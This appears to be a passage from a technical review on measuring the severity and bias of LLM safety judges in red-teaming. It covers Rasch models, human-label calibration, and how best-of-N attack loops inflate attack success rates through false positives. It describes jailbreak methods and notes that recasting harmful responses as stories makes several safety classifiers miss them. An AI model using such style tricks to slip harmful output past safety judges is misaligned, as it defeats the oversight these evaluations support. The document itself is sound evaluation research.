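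The same problem arises with human judges. In Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, separate pairs of judges rate separate groups of scientists, so we can't tell from the data whether the top scientist, Betty, was the best or had lenient judges. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* calls such groups disconnected subsets and warns that the program reports only one of infinitely many equally good solutions. Disconnection doesn't affect standard errors or fit statistics, so a table of severities can look precise even when the comparison between groups is arbitrary. Raw scores don't avoid the problem, because using them means assuming that all judges are equally severe, as Winsteps' *Subset detection = Yes* points out.

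The solution is to have both judges score some of the same responses. After the searches finish, researchers can pool the saved outputs of both loops, draw a sample and have each judge score all of it. They should keep these extra verdicts out of the searches, which would otherwise adapt to them.

The shared responses must include some on which the judges disagree. Under the rule in *Subset connectedness*, two judges are linked only if each sometimes scores higher than the other, either directly or through other judges. A shared set of only plain refusals and unmistakable weapons instructions would not link the judges, because they would all score each response alike. The program's check for disconnected subsets can miss a clean split between responses everyone scores high and responses everyone scores low, although the split appears as a wide gap in the estimates.

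Indirect links between judges are weaker than direct ones. If judge A shares responses only with B, B only with C, and so on, the errors accumulate. With a standard error of .28 per link and independent errors, a chain of four links has a standard error of .56. *Judging Plans and Facets* warns that long links are unstable in designs that minimize the number of ratings. Human panels sometimes need such designs to save labour, but a language model can usually score the whole shared set.

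*Subset connectedness* also offers two remedies for data already collected. One is to treat the separated conditions as equal. Here that would mean assuming that the judges are equally severe, which would leave no differences in severity to estimate. The other is to assume that the groups of responses are equally harmful on average. That is reasonable if researchers assigned finished responses to judges at random, but not if each judge's verdicts guided the search that produced them.

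### Correcting human labels

The model can also adjust the human labels that researchers use to check a judge, since annotators differ in severity too. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied it to ratings of news summaries. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four qualities, each from 1 to 7. Many summaries had only one rater, but others had several, which linked the raters.

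Their version gives each rater separate thresholds, written τ_jk instead of τ_k. This can distinguish a severe rater from one who avoids both ends of the scale. A rater who avoids the ends has thresholds that are far apart, because the middle categories cover a wide range. One rater was both severe and reluctant to use the extremes.

The T5 model had the highest raw average of any system for its summaries. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. The unusual rater had scored one of these two models, so that model's low raw average may have reflected the rater's severity.

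The new ranking is less well supported than the finding that raters differed, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each source of summaries. Each fit had its own zero, and they describe no step that puts the fits on a common scale. They tried to include the source as a facet in a single model but could not estimate that model because of identification problems, and they call the work a proof of concept.

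A single fit of the model to harm labels on shared responses would show which annotators flag more readily than their colleagues, but not whether the group's average severity is right or whether the annotators share a mistaken definition of harm.

### When a judge has more than one severity

The basic model gives each judge one severity for all material. To test this, researchers add an interaction term:

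ln[P_nijkm / P_nij(k−1)m] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k − β_jm

Here m is an attack, a target or a harm category, and β_jm is the judge's extra severity for it. At harm level 0, a judge with overall severity 0 and interactions of +1 for fraud and −1 for self-harm flags 27% of fraud responses and 73% of self-harm responses.

The *aipsy-judge* results on chatbot safety show a reversal of this kind. GPT-5 was about 1.4 logits more severe than Claude on unsafe advice but half a logit less severe on failures to keep proper boundaries. These figures are rough because they come from overall flag rates rather than matched verdicts. Averaging the two gaps makes GPT-5 about half a logit more severe, which understates the gap on advice and gets the direction wrong on boundaries.

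A single severity number stops being useful when the judges' severity ranking changes across the conditions being compared, or when the interactions are as large as the effect under study. In either case, researchers should report severity separately for each condition. An interaction of half a logit can turn a 5% ASR into 8%, or a 50% ASR into 62%. If two targets differ by only three points, an interaction of that size could explain the whole difference. Mu similarly notes that agreement figures can hide systematic errors on one family of attacks.

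The *mfrmr Linking and DFF Guide* recommends testing for interactions only after checking that the data are connected and on a common scale. Ten judges and 12 harm categories give 120 interaction terms, about six of which would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The terms are measured relative to the panel, so an error that every judge makes on one attack won't show up as an interaction.

Interactions between judge and target matter most when researchers compare models from different developers. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimated that a GPT-4 judge favoured models from its own family by .411 logits on MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot questions. A bias of that size raises the favoured model's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 60%.

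They report no confidence interval for this figure, and it may have the same problem as the attack loops. They describe their data as judged by GPT-4, and if it was the only judge of those models, favouritism and real superiority would produce identical scores. Models from the judge's family also moved up after the corrections, although removing favouritism alone should have moved them down. The corrections for answer length and position may explain this.

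### Must all judges be equally sharp?

In the Rasch model, raising the harm level by one logit raises every judge's log-odds of flagging by one. Other models from item response theory, the wider family of statistical models for test answers, let judges differ in discrimination, or how sharply they respond to harm:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a_j(θ_n − α_j)

Here are two invented judges, both with severity 0.

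| Chance of a flag | Harm level −2 | Harm level 0 | Harm level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp judge, a = 2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Blunt judge, a = 0.5 | 27% | 50% | 73% |

The blunt judge reports a higher ASR than the sharp judge on a well-defended target whose responses are mostly mild, but a lower ASR on a weak target. Neither judge is more severe in general, and no single severity correction would make their ASRs match.

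In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) changed judges' prompts slightly, with typing errors, line breaks or synonyms, and gave each version its own discrimination and thresholds. They rejected the partial credit model, a Rasch-family model, because it assumes equal discrimination, which is restrictive when prompts differ in sensitivity. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) gave each judge its own discrimination and general tendency, and added terms for changes in the answer order or rubric.

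Supporters of the Rasch approach object that this gives up the main benefit of measurement. In his introduction *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009), Thomas Eckes writes that models with a discrimination parameter lack measurement invariance, the property that estimates for the things rated do not depend on which raters took part, and estimates for the raters do not depend on which things they rated. The Rasch model has this property only when the data fit the model. Sachdeva and Boudol therefore treat poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the definition of what is being measured, rather than as a reason to adjust the model.

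A Rasch analyst would rewrite a blunt judge's prompt or drop the judge, whereas the rival models keep the judge but give its verdicts less weight. In the Rasch model, if five judges score every response, any three flags imply the same harm level. In the rival models, flags from sharp judges count for more, and a judge looks sharp when its verdicts closely follow the rest of the panel's. If four judges mistake parodies for harm and a fifth does not, the fifth may look blunt and lose influence. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that their latent value represents the panel's consensus and not the truth. The Rasch harm level is also a consensus, but it gives the dissenting judge's verdicts equal weight.

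Neither study shows that differences in discrimination are needed. Ba and colleagues used their model to predict when a majority of judges would be wrong on five benchmarks of general tasks. On the largest set of human preferences, the majority was wrong on 34% of items. It was wrong on 19.5% of the half that the model rated least risky, compared with 22.2% of the half that the best of four simpler measures rated least risky. But they did not test a version with equal discrimination, so the gain may have come from other parts of the model. Their fitting procedure also pulls every judge's discrimination toward 1, the value that the Rasch model assumes for all judges.

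They analysed the probability that the judge assigned to each verdict instead of the verdict itself, which would be useful in either approach. Even when every judge flags a response, some are more certain than others, and those differences can provide information about severity.

Choi and colleagues found that none of seven judges met their standards for prompt stability and reliability on every criterion. GPT-4o, for example, met them on three of four criteria for summaries but was too sensitive to the prompt on coherence. Their comparison with human ratings is less informative about severity, because they fitted each judge separately and assumed that latent quality was centred on zero. A judge that scored everything one point lower would get different thresholds but nearly the same estimates of latent quality, so the measured distance between judge and human would barely change.

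A team choosing judges for a new study can require equal discrimination, as the Rasch model does, because it can replace a judge that doesn't fit. A team interpreting published ASRs can't replace the judges, and a model that lets discrimination vary may describe them better. Either team can fit both models and check whether the judges' order of severity changes within the range of harm levels in the data.

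### One dimension and independent errors

Both kinds of model place all responses on a single line from less to more harmful. This fails if some judges assess compliance and others assess potential harm, because the model would place a complete but harmless parody somewhere in between. Katoch and colleagues call their own single dimension of ability an approximation.

Researchers can detect this problem in the residuals. If compliance judges all flag parodies more often than the Rasch model predicts and harm judges all flag them less often, residuals will correlate positively within each group and negatively between groups. Researchers should then fit the model to each group separately. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish ran similar checks on ratings of four qualities of summaries and found that one dimension was roughly adequate, though four qualities are too few for a strong test.

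The models also assume that judges' errors are independent of one another once harm level and severity are known. Judges from the same developer are likely to violate this assumption, and repeated calls to one judge certainly do. If a researcher entered each verdict in the 300-response example three times, the standard error would shrink from .28 to .16 without any new information.

Errors that all judges share distort estimates of severity less than estimates of harm levels. If two judges both mistake a parody for harm, the effect is the same as raising the parody's harm level for both. That effect cancels when researchers count the judges' disagreements, so the estimated difference in severity can be right even when the estimated harm levels are wrong.

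*Beyond Score Alignment* tested whether humans and language models find the same cases hard to judge. It fitted one statistical model to the scores that eight human raters gave 1,600 news summaries, and another to the scores that 17 small language models gave the same summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at .37. The study then measured difficulty by how far the ratings of each summary on each quality typically fell from the statistical model's predictions. On this measure, the correlation between humans and language models was only .15.

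Restricting the comparison to expert raters and the larger language models raised the rank correlation for quality to .69, but the correlation for difficulty was still only .09. Adding an interaction between rater and quality did not change the conclusion. Random noise may explain part of the low correlation, since each difficulty score averages only a few residuals. If the result carries over to harm, disagreement among language models would be a poor predictor of which responses human annotators find difficult.

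Separate fits suit this question because neither group influences the other's scale. They can't show which group is more severe on average, because each scale has its own zero. To compare average severity, researchers need to fit both groups together on shared responses, or fix the harm levels at the human estimates and then estimate each language model's severity.

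## Language models measured as raters of hateful text

To fix harm levels at human estimates, researchers need texts that many people have already rated on one scale. Such a collection exists for hate speech, and Sachdeva and Boudol used it in August 2026 to compare the severity of language models and human raters. Of the published studies that use Rasch measurement, theirs is the closest to harm judging in red teaming, although the models rated comments written by people rather than a target model's responses.

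### A scale built from human ratings

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 comments collected from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit in 2019, with ratings from 11,143 annotators in the United States. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) began by defining levels of hatefulness, from support for a group, through neutral remarks, hostility and dehumanization, to threats of violence and calls for genocide.

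Annotators then answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was disrespectful, insulted or dehumanized a group, or was hate speech overall. In the Rasch analysis, question difficulty ranged from −2.62 logits for negative sentiment to 3.11 for calls for genocide, in roughly the order the theory predicted.

Each annotator rated 26 comments, six of them from a small reference set that hundreds of other people also rated. This connected all the annotators in a single network, so Kennedy and colleagues could tell a severe annotator from one who had rated a mild batch of comments. They excluded almost a third of the annotators, many of them for erratic ratings or for rarely noticing that a comment was about an identity group. Reliability was .94 for both the comment scores and the annotators' severities.

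Kennedy and colleagues did not use agreement as their main test of quality, because annotators with different severities ought to disagree about some comments, and several annotators can agree on a biased reading. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports weak agreement, with values generally below .5 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for any number of raters. Merging answer options raised agreement, because people had trouble telling neighbouring options apart. For instance, the five options for violence and genocide were reduced to yes or no.

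### Three calibrations

Sachdeva and Boudol put the same ten questions to nine language models and fitted the many-facet Rasch model in three ways.

| Calibration | Ratings used | What the fit estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | The full corpus | Comment scores, question difficulties, annotators' severities, thresholds |
| Models only | Nine models on 5,990 comments | The same quantities, on a scale set by the models |
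| Models anchored to humans | Mainly nine models on 70 reference comments | Only the models' severities and thresholds |

The anchored fit keeps the comment scores and question difficulties at their human values, so the models' ratings can't change what counts as hateful, and a model that flags more readily than people do gets a low severity. The models-only fit shows what scale would result if nobody had collected human ratings.

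### Severity below the median human

All nine models had lower severity than the median human rater. To show the size of the differences, the last column of this table gives each model's chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers when a rater with severity 0 would be equally likely to choose either. The capability index is a general measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

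| Model | Capability index | Severity (logits) | Chance of the more hateful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | −0.26 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9 | −0.40 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | −0.43 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5 | −0.49 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | −0.54 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | 38.6 | −0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3 | −0.76 | 68% |
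| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.5 | −1.27 | 78% |

Asking the questions one at a time instead of all together changed the severity of six models by less than .2 logits but lowered MiniMax's by .63.

These severities are averages over ten questions, and the difference between models and people varied by question. When Sachdeva and Boudol added an interaction between model and question, they found that every model was even more likely to say yes to the overall hate speech question than its average severity implied. The models were generally less likely to say yes to the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide than their averages implied.

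On some comments this was enough to reverse the direction. One comment told an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language. About 65% of people but only 22% of the models called it dehumanizing. Another comment described violence against disabled people, and 75% of people but only 11% of the models considered it a call for genocide. These examples aren't typical, because Sachdeva and Boudol picked them from the largest disagreements. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the most serious questions literally but apply the hate speech label to any negative language near a mention of a group, perhaps because of safety training, though they did not test that explanation.

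The hate speech question also shows that agreement among models can be a misleading sign of how well they match human judgment. The models agreed with one another much more than people did (an alpha of .861 against .662), but their average agreement with the median human answer was the lowest for any of the ten questions (a weighted kappa of .700).

### The correlation with capability

Across 33 models, severity rose with the capability index (r = .52). The nine main models were all less severe than the median human, so the more capable ones among them tended to be closer to the human median.

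The correlation is imprecise. It rests on 34 data points, two of which are Kimi K2.5 accessed through different services. A 95% interval runs from about .22 to .73, and it should be wider if models from the same developer resemble one another. The correlation also depends on which models are included. Among the nine in the table it is .91, but it falls to .73 when Llama 3.3 70B is removed.

The cause of the relationship is also unclear. More capable models tend to be newer, to reason before answering, and to have had different post-training (the later training that shapes how a model responds to users). Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that any of these differences, or better judgment about nuance, could explain it. Separating these explanations would require comparing models that differ in only one respect.

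The correlation also doesn't show drift, because the analysis compares many models instead of following one judge over time. Even models from a single provider sometimes had very different severities. A team that replaces its judge with a more capable model has some reason to expect a more severe judge, and hence a lower attack success rate (ASR) on the same responses, but it could easily get a less severe judge and a higher ASR.

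### The same order on a different scale

The models-only scale ranked the 5,990 comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of .916. *Beyond Score Alignment* found a much lower correlation, .37, between human and model estimates of the quality of news summaries. The comments range from friendly remarks to calls for mass killing, so they are easier to order than summaries of similar quality. Sachdeva and Boudol also kept only comments for which at least 75% of annotators agreed on the group concerned, which may have removed some confusing ones.

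The questions lined up less well. Sachdeva and Boudol shifted the human scale so that the sentiment question had the same difficulty on it as on the models' scale. The questions about respect, attack and insult then had similar spacing on both scales, but those about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. A difference in units can't explain this, because it would have stretched the whole scale and not just the upper end.

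The spacing can matter more than the order for an attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a red team counts a response as a success if the judge agrees that it calls for violence. A judge with the models' scale would require a more extreme response before agreeing than a human annotator would, even if both ranked the responses identically.

With the original five answer options, the models' thresholds were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack, but had no consistent order for dehumanization, violence and genocide. The models still agreed closely on violence, with an alpha of .758. Models can agree despite disordered thresholds if they jump from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and do so on the same comments. The middle options then add little information, and a cutoff placed among them is arbitrary. People had similar difficulty with these questions, so the questions may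 be partly at fault.

### Question order and target groups

Sachdeva and Boudol next reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last. This raised the severity of most models, but the change was statistically significant only for the four with the lowest capability scores: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5.

For these four, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. An even chance would fall to 43% with the smallest shift and 35% with the largest. The largest shift, .61 logits, exceeds the gap between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 in the table. The reversed prompt, as printed in the paper, also lacks an example of dehumanization that the original includes, so order may not account for the whole effect. Teams that score responses with a rubric of several questions should at least keep the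 questions in a fixed order.

The models' severity also depended on which group a comment was about. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated an interaction between each of the nine models and each of 14 groups, and 82 of the 126 interactions were significant. Even at a 10% significance level, chance alone would produce about 13. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jews. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. The more capable models also flagged comments about Black people less readily than predicted, while the less capable ones flagged them more readily.

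These terms could reflect bias in the annotators rather than in the models. The anchored fit treats the human scores as correct, so if annotators underestimated hatred of Muslims, an unbiased model would appear to flag such comments too readily. More than 80% of the annotators identified as white and 42% as Christian. Sachdeva and colleagues cite earlier work on the same corpus in which annotators were more likely to see hate in comments about groups they belonged to. The Rasch model adjusts for each annotator's average severity but not for a bias that most of them share.

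*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found that language models over-flagged TikTok comments about border control. Removing that topic barely changed the overall results, because it made up only about 1% of the test set and 3% of the disagreements between people and models. A real interaction between rater and topic can therefore have little effect on an overall rate, but this one would matter a great deal to someone who wanted a separate figure for border control.

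### A study in which people found more harm

In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found an offset in the opposite direction, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B all rating fewer responses harmful than graduate students did. Pairs of students gave 984 provocative requests to three small language models, Mistral, MPT and StableLM. They marked each response as harmless (0) or ranked it from 1 to 3 against the other harmful responses to the same request. The students rated 58% of Mistral's responses harmful, 61% of MPT's and 49% of StableLM's. The smallest gap between the students and a model was on MPT's responses, 56% of which Sonnet rated harmful.

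The age of these judges probably doesn't explain why they found less harm than people did. In Sachdeva and Boudol's data, less capable models flagged more readily, so judges from 2024 should have found more harm than people. Llama 3.3 70B flagged most readily of the nine models, yet the closely related Llama 3.1 70B was among the judges that found less harm than the students.

A more likely cause is that the students and the judges had different information. The students entered the requests themselves, but the judge prompts printed in the paper contain only the three responses. Advice to choose a secluded place looks harmless until one knows the question was how to rob somebody. Atil and colleagues could test this by adding the requests to the prompts and running the judges again.

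The students may also have been unusually ready to see harm, since they were completing an assignment about harmful output and part of their grade depended on agreeing with the graders. An offset is the difference between the models' severity and the people's, so its sign can change when the people change, even if the models do not. Atil and colleagues had two experts rate five requests from each pair of students, but they report only how similar the rankings were, not how many responses the experts considered harmful. The experts' rankings were closer to the students' than to any model's.

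The criterion was also broader. It covered vulgar language, privacy violations and anything illegal, immoral or unethical, which leaves more room for disagreement than ten specific questions about hatred. In a ranking, a mildly harmful response may look harmless beside a much worse one, and students and judges could have reacted differently to that contrast.

A Rasch analysis could resolve part of this. Each pair of students had its own requests, so the students' ratings alone can't separate a severe pair from a harmless batch. But the three judges rated every batch and the experts rated part of each one, which could link all the pairs if the raters disagreed in both directions. An analyst could reduce the ranks to harmful or harmless and estimate everyone's severity together, but still couldn't tell whether the missing requests caused the offset.

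### No general direction

Machine authorship doesn't by itself explain the reversal. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini relabelled 7,838 machine-written texts that people had already checked for hate. It changed 748 labels from non-hate to hate and 270 the other way. Sachdeva and Boudol found a difference in the same direction for comments.

The choice of model can reverse the direction of error even when the texts stay the same. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets. On offensive language, Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others. Kotte calls this leniency, but on a harm scale it is high severity. On hate speech, Mistral missed 5% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 60% of the rest, and Qwen behaved similarly. Zephyr missed 32% of the hateful tweets, but its false flags happened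 to offset these misses, so its estimate that 43.0% of tweets were hateful matched the correct share exactly. Kotte suspects that post-training is the cause, but the three models also differ in their underlying models and training data.

Studies of attack outputs also disagree on whether language model judges are harsher or more lenient than people. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared verdicts on 300 responses to jailbreak requests in ten languages. People called 136 unsafe, and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the judge counted fewer successful attacks than the human annotator. A team therefore needs human labels for its own judge, criterion and kind of response, because it can't take the direction or size of its judge's offset from the literature.

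### From comments to attack outputs

The procedure applies to red teaming better than the numbers do. Researchers could define levels of harm, write questions that span them, have people rate a linked set of responses, and anchor each new judge to the resulting scale. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend Rasch methods for judges of model output but tested the methods only on comments.

One obstacle is that a comment can be hateful in itself, whereas the success of an attack also depends on the request. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with human labels and found that the judge counted many human-labelled refusals as compliance but seldom made the reverse error. The judge's apparent low severity depends partly on the labelling guide, which also classed a response as a refusal if it kept the form of the request without the content.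 The researchers added this rule after their first audit, and under a different rule some of the judge's apparent errors would have been correct verdicts. Researchers would have to decide how a human scale for attack outputs treats such cases before anyone could measure severity on it.

The questions would also be harder to write. Insult, dehumanization and calls for genocide fit reasonably well on one scale, but a phishing email and instructions for making a toxin may not, so each harm category might need its own questions and its own anchoring. Most adults can recognise an insult, but only a specialist can tell whether a chemical procedure would work. A scale for such responses would depend on a few expensive experts instead of thousands of online workers, and each expert's severity would need to be estimated carefully.

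The material also differs. Kennedy and colleagues limited comments to 600 characters and chose many that were likely to be hateful. Some responses in Atil and colleagues' study exceeded 2,000 words, much of it repetition, and a judge could miss one harmful passage in a text that long. A well-defended target mostly refuses, and refusals provide little information about severity. An attack loop also keeps whatever its judge scores highly, whereas the people who posted comments in 2019 were not trying to influence a language model's verdict.

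## How attacks and repeated search change a judge's errors

A judge's error rates can change when the responses come from a different attack or target. Attack loops generate many responses for each request and keep the ones the judge flags, including those it flags by mistake. A small error rate per response can therefore become a large error in the share of requests counted as broken.

### Errors that depend on the target, the attack and the style

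Two of the judges in Wan and colleagues' comparison disagreed about which target was more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a larger reversal in results by Andriushchenko and colleagues. A rule-based judge gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The ChatGPT judge's rate was higher for Haiku but lower for Sonnet, so the two judges differed in more than severity.

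Some attacks also produce text that is hard to judge. An attack that appends nonsense to the request may lead the target to ramble or invent things, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that common judges mistake such answers for successes. Response length may also affect a judge's errors. HarmBench reports that the attack success rate fell as targets produced longer responses. Extra text at the end rarely makes harmful content harmless, so a more plausible explanation is that the judge's error rates change with length.

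The judges that Nguyen and colleagues used also disagreed about which attack was strongest. The language model judge ranked persuasive rephrasing first, counting it as successful on 52.7% of requests. The trained classifier counted it as successful on 6.7% and ranked translation attacks first. Some of this gap may be because the judges applied different criteria.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of style. They had a language model rewrite 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, as bulleted lists, formal news reports or stories. New human labels for the rewrites matched the original labels 99% to 100% of the time, so any change in the judges' error rates came from the style, and stories had the largest effect.

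| Judge | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The first three judges flagged fewer stories of both kinds, as if their severity had risen. Llama Guard 3 flagged slightly more. The HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 flagged almost the same share of the original responses, 55% and 54%, but 39% and 58% of the stories. A red team using the HarmBench classifier could therefore conclude that an attack based on fiction is weaker than a plain one, even though the responses are equally harmful.

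The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses to 24% but had little effect on the other judges, and bulleted lists made all four slightly more accurate. The test included only 50 harmful responses, so the rise from 12% to 36% is a change from 6 misses to 18, and two percentage points is a single response. The larger effects are consistent with preliminary tests of four judges on four benchmarks in *Judge Reliability Harness*. In those tests, no judge was reliable in every setting, and changes in formatting, phrasing or length were enough to cause failures.

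### How repeated attempts multiply false positives

Suppose a target never produces anything harmful, and the judge flags each harmless response with probability f. The chance that it flags none of N independent responses to a request is (1 − f)^N. If one flag is enough for the request to count as broken, the chance of a false success is

1 − (1 − f)^N

| Attempts per request | f = .001 | f = .01 | f = .02 |
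|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |

If a target never gives a harmful response and each request gets 100 attempts, the ASR per request is 63% when the judge's false positive rate is 1%, and 87% when it is 2%. An increase from 1% to 2% corresponds to a drop in severity of about 0.7 logits, well under the 1.1 logits that separated the nine language models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study of hateful comments. The same increase raises the ASR by one percentage point with a single attempt and by 23 with 100. Few validation studies label enough harmless responses to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate.

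The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between attacks that make different numbers of attempts. Suppose two attacks can each break the same 20 of 100 requests, and the judge recognises all 20. If the judge's false positive rate is 1%, the researcher would report about 71 broken requests for an attack that makes 100 attempts per request, but about 28 for one that makes 10. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects responses, and not just the judge's verdicts on single responses.

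Repeated attempts reduce the effect of missed harm. If a judge misses 25% of harmful responses and a search obtains five harmful responses for one request, the chance of missing all five is .25⁵, or about 0.1%, provided the misses are independent. In a long search, independent errors therefore tend to raise the ASR per request.

Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition without any attack by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2. With one response per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. With 100 responses per request, the ASR per request was 100% under refusal-phrase matching, 80% under the trained classifier and 50% under the language model judge. An informal manual review put it at about 42%, which is only a rough reference because it rests on one author's subjective judgment. Some of the increase seems to be real, since the target did occasionally comply, but the gap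 between 42% and 80% or 100% suggests that phrase matching and the classifier recorded many false successes.

If every request had the same chance of a flag, the classifier would have needed to flag only 1.6% of responses to reach 80%. At that rate, a test with one response for each of the 50 requests would have about a 45% chance of finding no flags. A clean result on single responses is therefore weak evidence that the judge will behave well in a search.

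Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test with 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2. They sampled 50 responses per request at a setting that makes the output very random, and the ASR per request was 83%. In the study that supplied the requests, the strongest of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same target, and most were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they show why an attack should be compared with a baseline in which the plain request gets the same number of attempts and the same judge. That baseline includes many of the judge's false positives, but not any that are triggered only by the attack's style of output.

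### When attempts share errors

Errors on repeated attempts at one request are seldom independent. A judge that mistakes a safe discussion of poisons for instructions will probably make the same mistake on the next attempt, while a request about tax fraud may never cause a false alarm. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a formula for attack success that covers this situation. They let the chance of a flag vary between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The chance of at least one flag in N attempts is then

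1 − Γ(a + b) Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + N)]

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The same formula works for false positives. The average false positive rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two verdicts on the same request is 1/(a + b + 1). Here are the results for a harmless target and 100 attempts per request.

| Correlation between verdicts on one request | Average f = .01 | Average f = .02 |
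|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 63% | 87% |
| .01 | 50% | 75% |
| .09 | 22% | 39% |
| 1 (same verdict every time) | 1% | 2% |

Shared errors reduce the number of requests falsely counted as broken because the false flags fall on the same few requests. The formula that assumes independent errors therefore overestimates that number, and by a considerable amount even when the correlation is small. Feng and colleagues report that common jailbreak pipelines usually have a below 1 and b below 2, which implies a correlation above .25. However, their fits combine genuine successes with false positives, so they don't measure the correlation among the errors alone.

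Correlated errors are harder to remove by requiring more flags. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses (f = .01), and a researcher counts a request as broken only after three of its 100 responses are flagged, instead of one. If the errors are independent, this rule cuts false successes from 63% to 8%. If the errors have a correlation of .09, it cuts them only from 22% to 11%. Calling the judge several times on the same response has a similar limit, because it can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

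Both formulas assume that the false positive rate stays constant throughout the search, but it rises if an attack loop's revisions drift toward text that the judge wrongly flags. The overall risk can then exceed even the estimate that assumes independent errors. With a false positive rate of 1% for the first 50 attempts and 5% for the next 50, a harmless target has a 95% chance of counting as broken, compared with 63% at a constant 1%.

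Using one judge for the search and another for the final score helps only if they make different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a method that generates many responses, picks one with a scoring model and passes it to a separate judge. The developers had trained both models the same way on different samples of similar data. When the final judge also picked the response, the attack success rate was only modestly higher, so the separation made little difference.

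Using the same judge to steer an attack and score it doesn't always produce a high score. Nguyen and colleagues used one language model to steer the attack PAIR and to score its results. That model counted PAIR as successful on 20.7% of requests, while the independent classifier counted it as successful on 46.0%. Each PAIR search could produce at most nine responses, so there were few to select from.

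The number of attempts can change which attack has the higher ASR, even when the judge stays the same. Using the HarmBench classifier, Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower ASR than another after one attempt per request but a higher ASR by 15 attempts. They also predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts from the results of 100, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. These are forecasts of how many requests the judge will flag, and without human labels we can't tell how many of those flags will be correct.

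### Human labels for flagged responses

The largest collection of human labels on this question comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which Leo Schwinn and colleagues published in March 2026. They ran five attacks on four open models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B), using 100 requests from HarmBench. The attacks differed in how much they relied on a judge or on repeated attempts.

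| Attack | Role of the judge or of repetition |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the request unchanged, with repeated sampling |
| GCG | Optimises an added string without using a judge |
| PAIR | Has a second model revise the request |
| Best-of-N | Makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request |
| GCG-REINFORCE | Uses a judge's scores to steer the optimisation |

The researchers classed PAIR as independent of the judge in its default setup, although they also describe it as using feedback from one.

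A trained version of StrongREJECT served as the screening judge and scored every response. People labelled only the responses it flagged, rating 6,642 of them from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Partial compliance with heavy caveats was enough for a 3, and instructions could count as harmful even if they wouldn't work. The research team labelled 2,370 responses and hired annotators labelled the rest. A check of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

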